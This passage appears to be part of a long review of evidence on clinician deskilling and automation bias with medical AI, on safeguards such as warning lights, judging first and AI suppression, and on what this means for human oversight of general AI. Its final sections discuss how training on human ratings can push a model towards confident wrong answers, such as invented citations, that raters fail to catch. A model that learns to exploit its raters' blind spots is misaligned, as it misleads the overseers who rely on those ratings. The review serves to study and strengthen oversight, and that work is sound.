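Both intervals include an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no change. But the interval for the experienced group also includes a loss of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the six-point fall in Poland. The study makes a large loss less likely but doesn't rule one out. Chance alone could explain the difference between the Polish and Norwegian odds ratios (0.69 and 0.93), and the two studies also measured detection differently.

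The rise in detection rate from 31.9% to 36.3% among inexperienced endoscopists mostly reflects a change in who performed the colonoscopies rather than learning. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the final phase, while two with above-average detection rates did about half of the group's total. If each endoscopist had done the same share of colonoscopies as in the first phase, the final rate would have been about 30%.

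Practice may also have hidden a small loss of skill in this group from using AI. Their final-phase colonoscopies took place an average of 17 months after those in the first phase, and doctors at their stage might be expected to improve over that time.

The experienced endoscopists are a weak test for a different reason. The software did not measurably help them while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it or made little use of it. If so, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

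### Whether the effect is temporary

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why the two studies differ. The Polish researchers measured unaided work while the same doctors were using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian researchers measured it after the AI was gone. Perhaps detection suffers while doctors are used to having AI and recovers once they are no longer used to it.

The Norwegian results are compatible with this but hardly test it. The experienced endoscopists' final phase came on average about four months after their AI phase, and the published rates combine all the colonoscopies from that final phase, so a dip lasting a few weeks would barely change them.

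A study of chest scans fits the idea better. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, used 980 CT scans that three senior radiologists had read before their hospital introduced AI for finding lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally cancer. After about 26 months of using the AI, the radiologists stopped and reread their own old scans without it. They read the scans again after three months without AI.

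They had originally reported at least one nodule on 37.8% of the scans. This fell to 26.5% just after they stopped using AI, then rose to 43.2% three months later. The changes were mainly in nodules of 5 mm or less. Nobody established which scans really contained nodules, so a higher figure could mean better detection or more false alarms.

The first reading was also part of ordinary patient care, while the other two were for research. Radiologists might take less care when no patient is waiting for the result, but that alone can't explain the dip, because the third reading was also for research and produced the highest figure. If the radiologists had simply regained what they had lost, the third figure should have been about 38%. It was well above that, which suggests that something else had changed too, such as their familiarity with the scans or their readiness to report tiny spots. With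 three radiologists, one person's change of habit could also have a large effect.

The strongest evidence against a dip during AI use comes from Japan. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI between 2021 and 2023 with 2,356 done without it on similar patients. Unaided detection did not decline over the three years, and it improved among endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived. The timing explanation predicts a decline here because, as in Poland, doctors were working unaided while AI was in use elsewhere in their practice.

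The doctors could have improved over the three years for other reasons, and the study had no group that never used AI. It was non-randomized and included 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* is otherwise enthusiastic but notes that the team included developers of the software.

A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that endoscopists found more of the larger adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Alternatively, sicker patients may have been examined without AI, since it would be surprising if software that marks polyps made doctors miss half of all cancers. Either way, the result concerns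 what happens while the AI is on and does not show that anyone lost skill.

A temporary loss of skill is therefore plausible for some clinicians, but the Japanese study suggests it is not inevitable. Nobody has yet shown a lasting loss among experienced doctors.

### Lost skill or reduced effort

Osmani doubts that clinicians with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Their continued practice supports him. Bainbridge argued that skills decay without use, but the Polish endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period and searched the bowel themselves in the rest.

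Budzyń and colleagues also favour an explanation based on motivation and attention. They cite an eye-tracking experiment, *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022). In it, 21 people with varying experience of colonoscopy watched 29 short videos twice, three weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. With the marks, their eyes travelled a median of 233 cm per video, about 6% less than the 249 cm without them. On videos without polyps, where people have to keep searching, the reduction was about 11%.

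The participants found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps in both conditions, so there was little room for reduced searching to do harm. With the marks on, they mistook normal tissue for a polyp more often, in a median of six videos instead of four. The experiment shows that people search less while the software is helping them, but not that they continue to search less when they know it is off, which would have had to happen in Poland.

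Where endoscopists look can affect how much they find. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, a news report from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a randomized trial in which a tracker followed 18 endoscopists' eyes and prompted them to look at the edges of the screen. They found adenomas in 53.3% of patients with the prompts and 39.2% without them, while spending about the same time looking. The prompts raised detection by 14 percentage points by changing the endoscopists' attention, not their ability to recognize an adenoma. A small shift in attention could easily account for the six-point drop in Poland.

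van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, offer a more favourable account. Doctors who can rely on a tool to spot polyps may turn their attention to other work, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. The letter calls this skill reallocation and considers it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish data cannot confirm that anything was reallocated, because the study did not measure whether the endoscopists had become better at something else. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own work as generating a hypothesis, not settling one.

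Reduced effort would be easier to reverse than lost skill, but a missed adenoma harms the patient just as much in either case. Reduced effort could also turn into lost skill if it lasted long enough. Many doctors now get far less unaided practice than those in Poland did. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 endoscopists in the health system for American veterans. About three-quarters used AI in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

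### Learners who train with AI

Bainbridge's worry about later generations applies to anyone who learns a skill with AI available. The clearest experiment on this is a randomized trial from Anthropic, summarized in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), in which Shen and Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and did not finish significantly faster. Although the participants were professionals, they were learning something new, so the result is about acquiring a skill rather than losing one.

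Screen recordings showed that engineers who used the AI to understand the library learned about as much as usual, while those who handed it the work learned less. The engineers chose how to use it, though, so those who were struggling may have been more likely to hand work over. The same summary describes a group of trials in which AI improved the immediate performance of 1,222 participants but made them worse when they later worked alone. The harm was mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

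AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI while studying scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test they took without it, and part of the gain remained a week later. Some students broke the rules on the first test, but the gain was still 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations without them, depending on how the researchers identified them. Here too, the students who benefited most had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

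Good work with AI is a poor guide to what a learner can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. Those who asked for its help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. The people who asked may have been weaker to begin with, but their performance with the AI consistently overstated how well they did without it. A supervisor who saw only a trainee's assisted work could likewise overestimate the trainee's unaided skill.

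The evidence on medical trainees is more encouraging but limited. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six young endoscopists in Poland. Three had trained with software that marks polyps and three without it, and each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies during training. The researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did after training, all without AI.

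Doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They found sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%. They also seem to have taken about a minute longer to withdraw the instrument, although the researchers lacked withdrawal times for 38% of the procedures. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that these doctors learned from frequent alerts during training to inspect the bowel more closely.

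The confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points, makes the result look more certain than it is. The interval reflects the 6,000 patients, but the comparison is really between two groups of three doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Endoscopists' detection rates vary widely for reasons unrelated to AI. Before using AI, the six experienced doctors in the Norwegian study had rates from 12% to 37%, so one unusually good trainee could have produced most of the gap.

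Still, the programming and colonoscopy results need not conflict. An engineer can let AI write the code and skip the thinking that would have taught them the library. A trainee whose software marks a possible polyp must still steer the colonoscope and decide whether the mark is right, with a supervisor watching. If that protected the trainees, never-skilling should be a greater danger where AI gives a finished answer, such as a language model's diagnosis with reasons.

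Troya and colleagues raise a possible exception. Endoscopists with high detection rates tend to look more at the bottom and sides of the screen, and trainees who wait for a mark to appear might never develop that habit. The six young endoscopists showed no sign of this, but nobody tracked their eye movements.

### What a decisive study would measure

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give an exact definition of what the colonoscopy studies were trying to measure. They call it the skilling effect. For decisions made at time *t*, it is

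λ(*t*) = average result at *t* for people who had AI until then and have just lost it − average result at *t* for the same people if they had never had AI.

A negative λ means deskilling, and a positive one means that people learned from the AI. Nobody can observe the same doctor both with and without a history of using AI, so researchers have to estimate λ by randomly assigning doctors to different histories. In Wang and Baiocchi's proposed design, some doctors always have AI, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some lose it at different times. With five time periods, that makes ten groups.

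Both groups then work during the same months, so a suspended screening programme or a busy winter would affect both the doctors who had just lost the AI and those who had never had it. The Polish and Norwegian studies had no group that never used AI, because everyone in them started using it. A trial that switches AI on and off for the same doctors has a related problem, since their unaided work may already reflect their experience with AI. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

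Such a study would need about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 25%. In practice it would need more, because results from the same endoscopist tend to be similar.

The skilling effect could also reflect either lost skill or reduced effort. Researchers could record withdrawal times and eye movements, and give the doctors a separate test in which they knew they had to find everything. If doctors who no longer had the AI did as well as before on the test but worse in ordinary practice, they would have kept the skill but stopped using it fully. Following them for several months without AI would show whether they recovered.

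Even then, the study would have measured how well doctors work alone, which is not the same as how well they catch an AI's mistakes. Let *h* again be the share of the AI's errors on which a clinician would be right alone, and *d* the share of those right answers that the clinician gives up. Leaving aside the few errors that people correct only because the AI's answer made them think again, the catch rate is

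*h*(1 − *d*).

In the experiment with British mammography readers, *h* was 71% and the catch rate was 39%, which makes *d* about 45%. If years of using AI reduced *h* by a fifth, as much as adenoma detection fell in Poland, the catch rate would drop to about 31%. If the readers instead kept all their skill but trusted the AI more, so that *d* rose to 55%, the catch rate would drop to about 32%. The harm would be nearly the same, but a test of unaided reading would detect only the loss of skill.

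An overall detection rate may not be a good measure of *h*, because it mostly reflects cases that the AI would also have got right. In the eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, the five polyps that the software took longest to mark included four of the five that people took longest to find. Doctors could therefore keep a respectable adenoma detection rate while getting worse at finding the few polyps that the software misses. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately. To measure error-catching, the audit with AI would also need to include enough cases that the AI gets wrong, and to compare doctors who have used it for years with doctors who have just started.

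## Which safeguards restore error detection

Clinicians miss an AI's errors for different reasons, which call for different safeguards. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found that the literature it covered mostly recommends safeguards without assessing whether they work.

Researchers have tested two of the main proposals on clinicians: showing them a warning light and having them judge the case before they see the AI's answer. The evidence on disclosing error rates comes mostly from mock jurors, and the evidence on hiding doubtful AI advice comes from calculations and simulations. For routine work with AI, planted test cases and scheduled practice without AI are still only ideas.

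### A warning light from other models

When advice is fluent, doctors have little indication of which recommendations need checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues tried to give them one. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional access to recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

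A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, to set general expectations, and a traffic light with a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation. The researchers derived these ratings by averaging the output of three language models from different families.

The physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, the gain on the other three was about 15 points. But a green light may have persuaded some physicians to accept sound advice they would otherwise have doubted, so part of the gain may not come from catching errors. The trial can't show which of the two signals helped, because the same physicians saw both.

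The warning came from machines, so the gain depends on those models not sharing ChatGPT's error. Let *s* be the share of the AI's errors on which the light turns red, *r* the share of errors that physicians catch under a red light, and *g* the share they catch under a green one. Their catch rate is

*sr* + (1 − *s*)*g*.

Suppose physicians catch 40% of errors with no light, 70% under a red light, and only 20% under a green one because it reassures them. The light then helps only if it turns red on more than 40% of the errors. If the other models miss 80% of the errors, the light stays green on those, and physicians catch only 30% of errors overall, fewer than they would without the light.

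Planted errors probably make such a light look better than it would be in practice. Other models could presumably solve many of the cases in which Qazi and colleagues planted an error, but a model's own mistakes tend to occur on hard cases, which other models are also more likely to get wrong. Goel's team found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Running three extra models costs little compared with a physician's time, but a red light on correct advice takes up some of that time and may lead the physician to override the advice.

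### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Overseers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's have their own answer to compare it with. Pesapane recommends this to radiology residents as the "cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer, but the experiments suggest the protection is weak.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's estimates from the start, and eight recorded their own judgements first and could then revise them. On the findings that experts should find easiest to agree about, the results were:

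| | AI shown from the start | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

With so few radiologists, both differences could be due to chance. If the estimates are accurate, judging first would raise accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and lower it by two when the AI is right. It would therefore improve average accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings.

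The radiologists who judged first rarely changed their judgements after seeing the AI's. They changed only 70 of 10,560, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

Breast radiologists accepted the AI's wrong answers much more often in an experiment by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers had shifted the AI's category by one step in 30% of them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed the wrong category in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct answer for it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they judged first. Heat maps roughly halved both rates, though the radiologists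 saw them only on their third reading of the same cases.

The small gap may overstate the protection. The first figure could include radiologists who would have chosen the wrong category anyway, but the second could not. Radiologists may also find it easy to change an answer by one step on a graded scale, which could explain why this group revised their answers much more readily than the veterinary radiologists did.

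Clinicians are sometimes right to revise a first judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some residents who changed a mammogram's category after seeing the AI's output said it had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A hospital could ask clinicians for such reasons to learn whether they had looked at the image again or simply deferred to the AI, at least as far as clinicians know their own motives.

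The added time varies. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image either way. In the trial with 70 clinicians that Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who answered first averaged 688 seconds per case, and those who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 631. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to a clear 92 seconds when the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions.

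The clinicians who answered first also scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right and nobody had planted errors, so the trial measured how much clinicians lose by holding back from good advice. It could not show how well answering first protects them when the AI is wrong.

Even if judging first changes no one's mind, it leaves a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's answer. Once the true diagnosis is known, a hospital can use these records to work out how often its clinicians could have corrected the AI and how often they gave up a right answer.

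### Telling readers how often the AI is wrong

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI score of 0.2 has to decide how much weight to give it. *Is a score enough?* (Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing two error rates with each score. The false discovery rate is the share of exams with that score or higher that contain no disease. The false omission rate is the share of exams with a lower score that contain disease. A hospital would calculate both from its own past cases, because rates from the manufacturer's patients may not apply to the hospital's.

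In their example, a woman who scores 0.2 or more has about a one in 50 chance of cancer (a false discovery rate of 98%), and a woman who scores lower has a 0.24% chance (the false omission rate). The lower score is less reassuring than it seems, because if 0.3% to 0.5% of all screened women have cancer, 0.24% is still between about half and four fifths of the average risk.

The same figure could mislead in the other direction. In the earlier example, the software misses 12 of 40 cancers and leaves 9,000 exams unmarked, so its false omission rate is only 0.13% even though it misses 30% of the cancers. A radiologist who saw only the 0.13% might search unmarked exams less carefully. Also showing the share of cancers missed would make that less likely.

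Bernstein and colleagues present all this as a hypothesis and propose testing it by having radiologists read the same images with and without the error rates. An earlier experiment, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), suggests that a general statement of accuracy is not enough. The researchers truthfully told radiologists that the simulated AI had an AUC above 0.85, then had them read 90 chest X-rays, 12 of which came with a wrong AI result.

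| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI called the X-ray normal | Healthy patients sent for a CT scan when the AI called the X-ray abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The first column of results comes from only four X-rays and five radiologists, and the condition with boxes always came last. The radiologists who used the AI were easy to mislead even though they all knew its overall accuracy. Because all of them had this information, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

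The radiologists sent fewer healthy patients for scans when they believed the AI's result would not stay on file. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer to radiologists when its finding is on record. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment that gives this concern some basis. Mock jurors considering a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed sided with the patient 56.3% of the time when no AI was involved and 72.9% when the AI had flagged the bleed. The 72.9% fell to 48.8% when jurors learned the AI's false discovery rate.

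Disclosure may therefore make it easier for a radiologist to act on a disagreement, but nobody has measured this. Reminding people that they are responsible seems less promising. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that in a study of hiring decisions, telling users that the final choice was theirs did not help.

### Hiding advice that is likely to mislead

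If a hospital can predict which of the AI's answers are likely to mislead, it can hide them and leave the clinician to decide alone, which is called AI suppression. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, after an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee scans. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining mistakes. They found a range of AI outputs that was especially likely to mislead and estimated that hiding those outputs would reduce automation bias by 41.7%.

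The benefit is small in absolute terms. The remaining mistakes made up 3.6% of readings, so automation bias caused errors in about 1.6% of readings, and suppression would prevent errors in about 0.7%. Suppression would also hide some correct answers that clinicians needed. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* that the knee study did not assess the effect on overall performance.

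Hiding the AI's answers for a group of cases improves accuracy only if the wrong answers would hurt more than the right ones would help. Suppose wrong advice lowers clinicians' accuracy by 30 percentage points and right advice raises it by 10. A hospital should then hide the answers only where more than a quarter of them are wrong. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time overall, those are cases where it errs more than five times as often as usual. Cases where the AI is uncertain may be a good place to look, since those were the cases where it mainly did harm in Agarwal's chest X-ray experiment.

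Brown and colleagues used a second model, called an auditor, to predict when the first would be wrong or uncertain, and hid the first model's output in those cases. They tested this on emergency department records from two American hospitals, with simulated clinicians. When the AI was better than the clinicians, clinicians assisted by this system outperformed clinicians alone. However, help from a better AI could produce that result even if hiding some of its output had no benefit.

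The simulation also left out false reassurance, the error that is hardest to catch, because the simulated clinicians changed their minds only when the AI predicted that a patient was sicker than they had thought. In mammography, suppressing the software's marks could even create false reassurance, because a radiologist might think the software had found nothing. The screen would have to show that the software had given no opinion.

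An auditor can also fail without warning. Brown and colleagues trained theirs on errors the AI made on its training data, and they caution that such an auditor may miss errors on new kinds of patients.

### Planted cases, unaided practice and training

A hospital can't use these measures to determine how many AI errors its own staff catch, but it could find out by adding unannounced cases with known AI errors to their work. Imaging Technology News describes a laboratory version in which researchers inserted 150 errors into 100 radiology reports, then asked six radiologists and GPT-4 to find them. Because the radiologists knew they were looking for errors, the exercise tested their ability to recognize errors but not whether they would look for them on an ordinary day.

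Evans and colleagues came closer to ordinary conditions by adding 100 mammograms to a clinic's workload, and no one recognized an added case. Their study did not involve AI, but a hospital could do the same with exams that its software had wrongly cleared. Estimating one radiologist's catch rate to within about ten percentage points would take around 90 such exams. At the German programme's average of 39 seconds per exam, reading them would take about an hour. Most of the work would be collecting genuine AI errors and making sure that no planted result led to a letter to a patient.

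Adding 90 exams with cancers the software missed to 10,000 that already included 12 would also make such misses more than eight times as common. Because of the prevalence effect, the measured catch rate would probably be higher than in a clinic without planted cases. If the hospital kept planting cases, though, the extra vigilance might help real patients too.

Pesapane suggests an easier safeguard, in which radiologists write down every disagreement with the AI. After a year, the notes would show where the tool tends to fail in that department. They would omit every error the radiologist accepted, so they couldn't be used to calculate what share of the AI's errors radiologists catch.

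Scheduled work without AI is meant to preserve the skill that lets a clinician judge a case alone. Nobody has tested how much is enough. Detection fell at the Polish centres but not at the Japanese one, though doctors in both countries still did many colonoscopies unaided. Patients seen on unaided days may miss out on the higher detection rates seen with AI in the colonoscopy trials. Practising on old images would avoid that problem, but it would not give doctors practice in handling the instrument.

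In 2026, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published a curriculum for using AI (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*). The society asks endoscopists to master ordinary endoscopy first, learn how AI works and where it fails, know about automation bias and related tendencies, and avoid relying on AI alone. It also asks hospitals to monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after introducing AI, and to consider withdrawing it if they see unwanted effects.

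Between 90% and 99% of the experts who voted agreed with each statement, but this is not evidence that the training works. Mori and colleagues write that no study, in endoscopy or elsewhere, had addressed training in how to interact with AI. In Qazi's first trial, wrong advice lowered the scores of physicians who had received AI training.

The curriculum does not require scheduled practice without AI. It mentions only that a period without AI might be needed to see how AI has affected endoscopists' abilities. The monitoring it does require could reveal a general decline but would reveal little about how often endoscopists catch the AI's mistakes.

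### Dividing the work instead of reviewing it

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol propose avoiding much of the problem by giving AI and radiologists separate jobs. AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* quotes Rajpurkar as saying that radiologists are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". Two of the three arrangements in their editorial, which RSNA (2025) announced, divide the work by stage. In one, the AI gathers background from the patient's records before the radiologist reads the scan. In the other, the radiologist reads the scan and the AI turns the findings into a written conclusion, which the radiologist can check fairly easily because the findings are their own.

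The third arrangement changes oversight most. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, the AI would handle some cases alone, radiologists would handle others, and the two would work together on the rest. A radiologist who never sees the AI's answer can't defer to it. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* argues that such a division could let each make up for the other's weaknesses, because their errors only partly overlap. But when only one of them sees a case, the other can't correct a mistake. The benefit depends on sending each case to whichever is more likely to get it right.

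No human checks the cases given to the AI alone, but in screening that check may add little on average, as the German study suggests. Dividing the cases could also help radiologists with the rest. If the software in the earlier example cleared 9,000 of 10,000 exams, the remaining 1,000 would contain 28 of the 40 cancers, so cancer would be seven times as common among the exams radiologists read as among all 10,000.

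The hospital's choice of threshold affects how many cancers go unread. Michael Bernstein told AJMC in *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that a more cautious threshold leaves fewer cancers among the cleared exams but gives radiologists more exams to read. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* plots this trade-off, including scenarios in which radiologists find 10% to 70% more cancers in the exams they keep.

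Screening programmes can also save work by using AI as one of two readers, so that no exam is left entirely to it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which AI replaced the second radiologist. The programme found about as many cancers with half the independent human readings, but 38% more cases needed arbitration. In the cohort study itself, the odds that a wrong first reading would be corrected were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI as when it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

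If the AI clears exams alone, a hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared exams to check whether the software has got worse. Suppose one in 750 cleared exams contains a cancer, and a faulty update doubles that rate. If radiologists read 15,000 of these exams and caught half of the cancers, they would find about 20 after the update, compared with 10 before it. Reading that sample once would take more than 160 hours, while the software continued to clear exams.

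## What this implies for oversight that relies on human judgement

Hospitals are not alone in relying on people to catch an AI system's errors. AI developers have people rate their models' answers, software companies have engineers review code that AI has written, and lawmakers require human oversight of AI in fields such as border control and medicine. Each of these oversight schemes calls for a different ability:

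| Oversight scheme | What the person does | Ability it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating answers during training | Scores a model's answers or picks the better of two | Telling a right answer from one that only looks right |
| Reviewing AI-written code or research | Reads the work before anyone uses it | Finding mistakes as fast as the AI produces work |
| Judging with AI critics or debaters | Weighs a model's criticisms, or two models' opposing arguments | Telling a real flaw from an invented one, and a sound argument from a persuasive one |
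| Legal duties of human oversight | Monitors a system and can overrule or stop it | Noticing errors and being free to act on them |

A rater's mistakes can spread further than a doctor's because developers train a model to produce the kind of answer that raters approve, so the model learns any mistake that raters make consistently. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn that unreliable ratings may reward behaviour that looks good but isn't. Researchers have found that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluate them.

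As models take on work that raters can't judge unaided, developers want AI to help the raters. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests showing raters criticisms written by a model. It also warns that raters may simply defer to an assistant that gives them an answer with a persuasive explanation. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the judge assesses the arguments instead of the task itself.

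### Where the clinical evidence applies

Some of the clinical findings aren't specific to medicine. Students in a flight simulator followed wrong instructions from a monitoring aid, and people searching for a letter T among Ls missed more of the targets that software had left unmarked. The break-even calculation applies to any reviewer of any system. Overseers of general AI are therefore probably prone to the same problems.

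Other findings depend on advantages that clinicians have. They trained for years to do the task without AI, their cases are of a familiar kind, and a biopsy or later diagnosis often shows who was right. A person checking a language model's legal argument may have none of these advantages. Lack of expertise matters most, because being sceptical of an answer isn't enough to find the right one.

Medicine doesn't always have a definite correct answer either. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes the diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, which depends partly on whether at least 10% of the cells in a bone marrow sample are plasma cells. Experts disagree about which borderline cells to count, sometimes enough to change the diagnosis, so a program's accuracy measures only its agreement with one group of experts. Overseers of general AI will often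 lack an agreed correct answer too. In those cases, nobody can calculate what share of the AI's errors they catch, and they can't learn from the ones they miss.

Training a model on human ratings can also teach it to make the mistakes that raters miss. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers and only 30% of wrong ones overall, but approve 95% of one kind of wrong answer, such as a confident claim with an invented citation. The raters would look reliable on average, but training would push the model towards that kind of answer. Catch rates from medicine could therefore be too optimistic, because most medical software, such as a mammography program, doesn't learn which of its mistakes clinicians overlook.

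Overseers of general AI also have some advantages over clinicians. They may have hours instead of seconds to check an answer, and they can search the web, run a program to see whether it works, or question the model. An organization can have several people check the same answer independently. Experiments with language models have tested some of these advantages.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

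The early results were encouraging. William Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and Nat McAleese and colleagues in 2024 found that criticisms written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries and code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that such critics can also invent problems. Jain and colleagues point out that people working with McAleese's critic did no better than the critic alone. Also in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone.

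*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed Bowman's data and found a less encouraging explanation for the results. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but people could also have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

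Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions, or 75%. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after questioning the model, so they still did worse than the model alone.

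These figures give a catch rate of 38%, since each person faced one wrong initial answer and 72 of the 192 ended up with the right one. People also ended up wrong on about 18% of the questions that the model had got right, so they were about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. To improve on this model, they needed to be more than three times as likely.

The 38% overstates how often people caught the model's errors themselves. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation, and in 12 others people were right by accident, from outside knowledge or without learning anything useful. In the remaining 40 cases, or 21% of the model's errors, people drew out contradictions, worked out the answer from the model's statements, or both.

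Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They were right more often than the other half when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall, 73% of their answers were right, compared with 69% for the other half, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling people about a possible bonus made no measurable difference. But the bonus depended on whether the model answered similar questions better when told to imitate how they had questioned it, so it gave them only an indirect reason to answer correctly.

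Doing more research didn't protect people from a model's mistakes either. In a second experiment by the same team, participants could look online for evidence about a model's answers. They became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. The model also guided some of them in their research, but this gave them no overall advantage.

### Help with checking facts

The most detailed evidence on how to help overseers comes from Jain and colleagues. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and asked people recruited online to judge whether each was accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable attempts that agreed.

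| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

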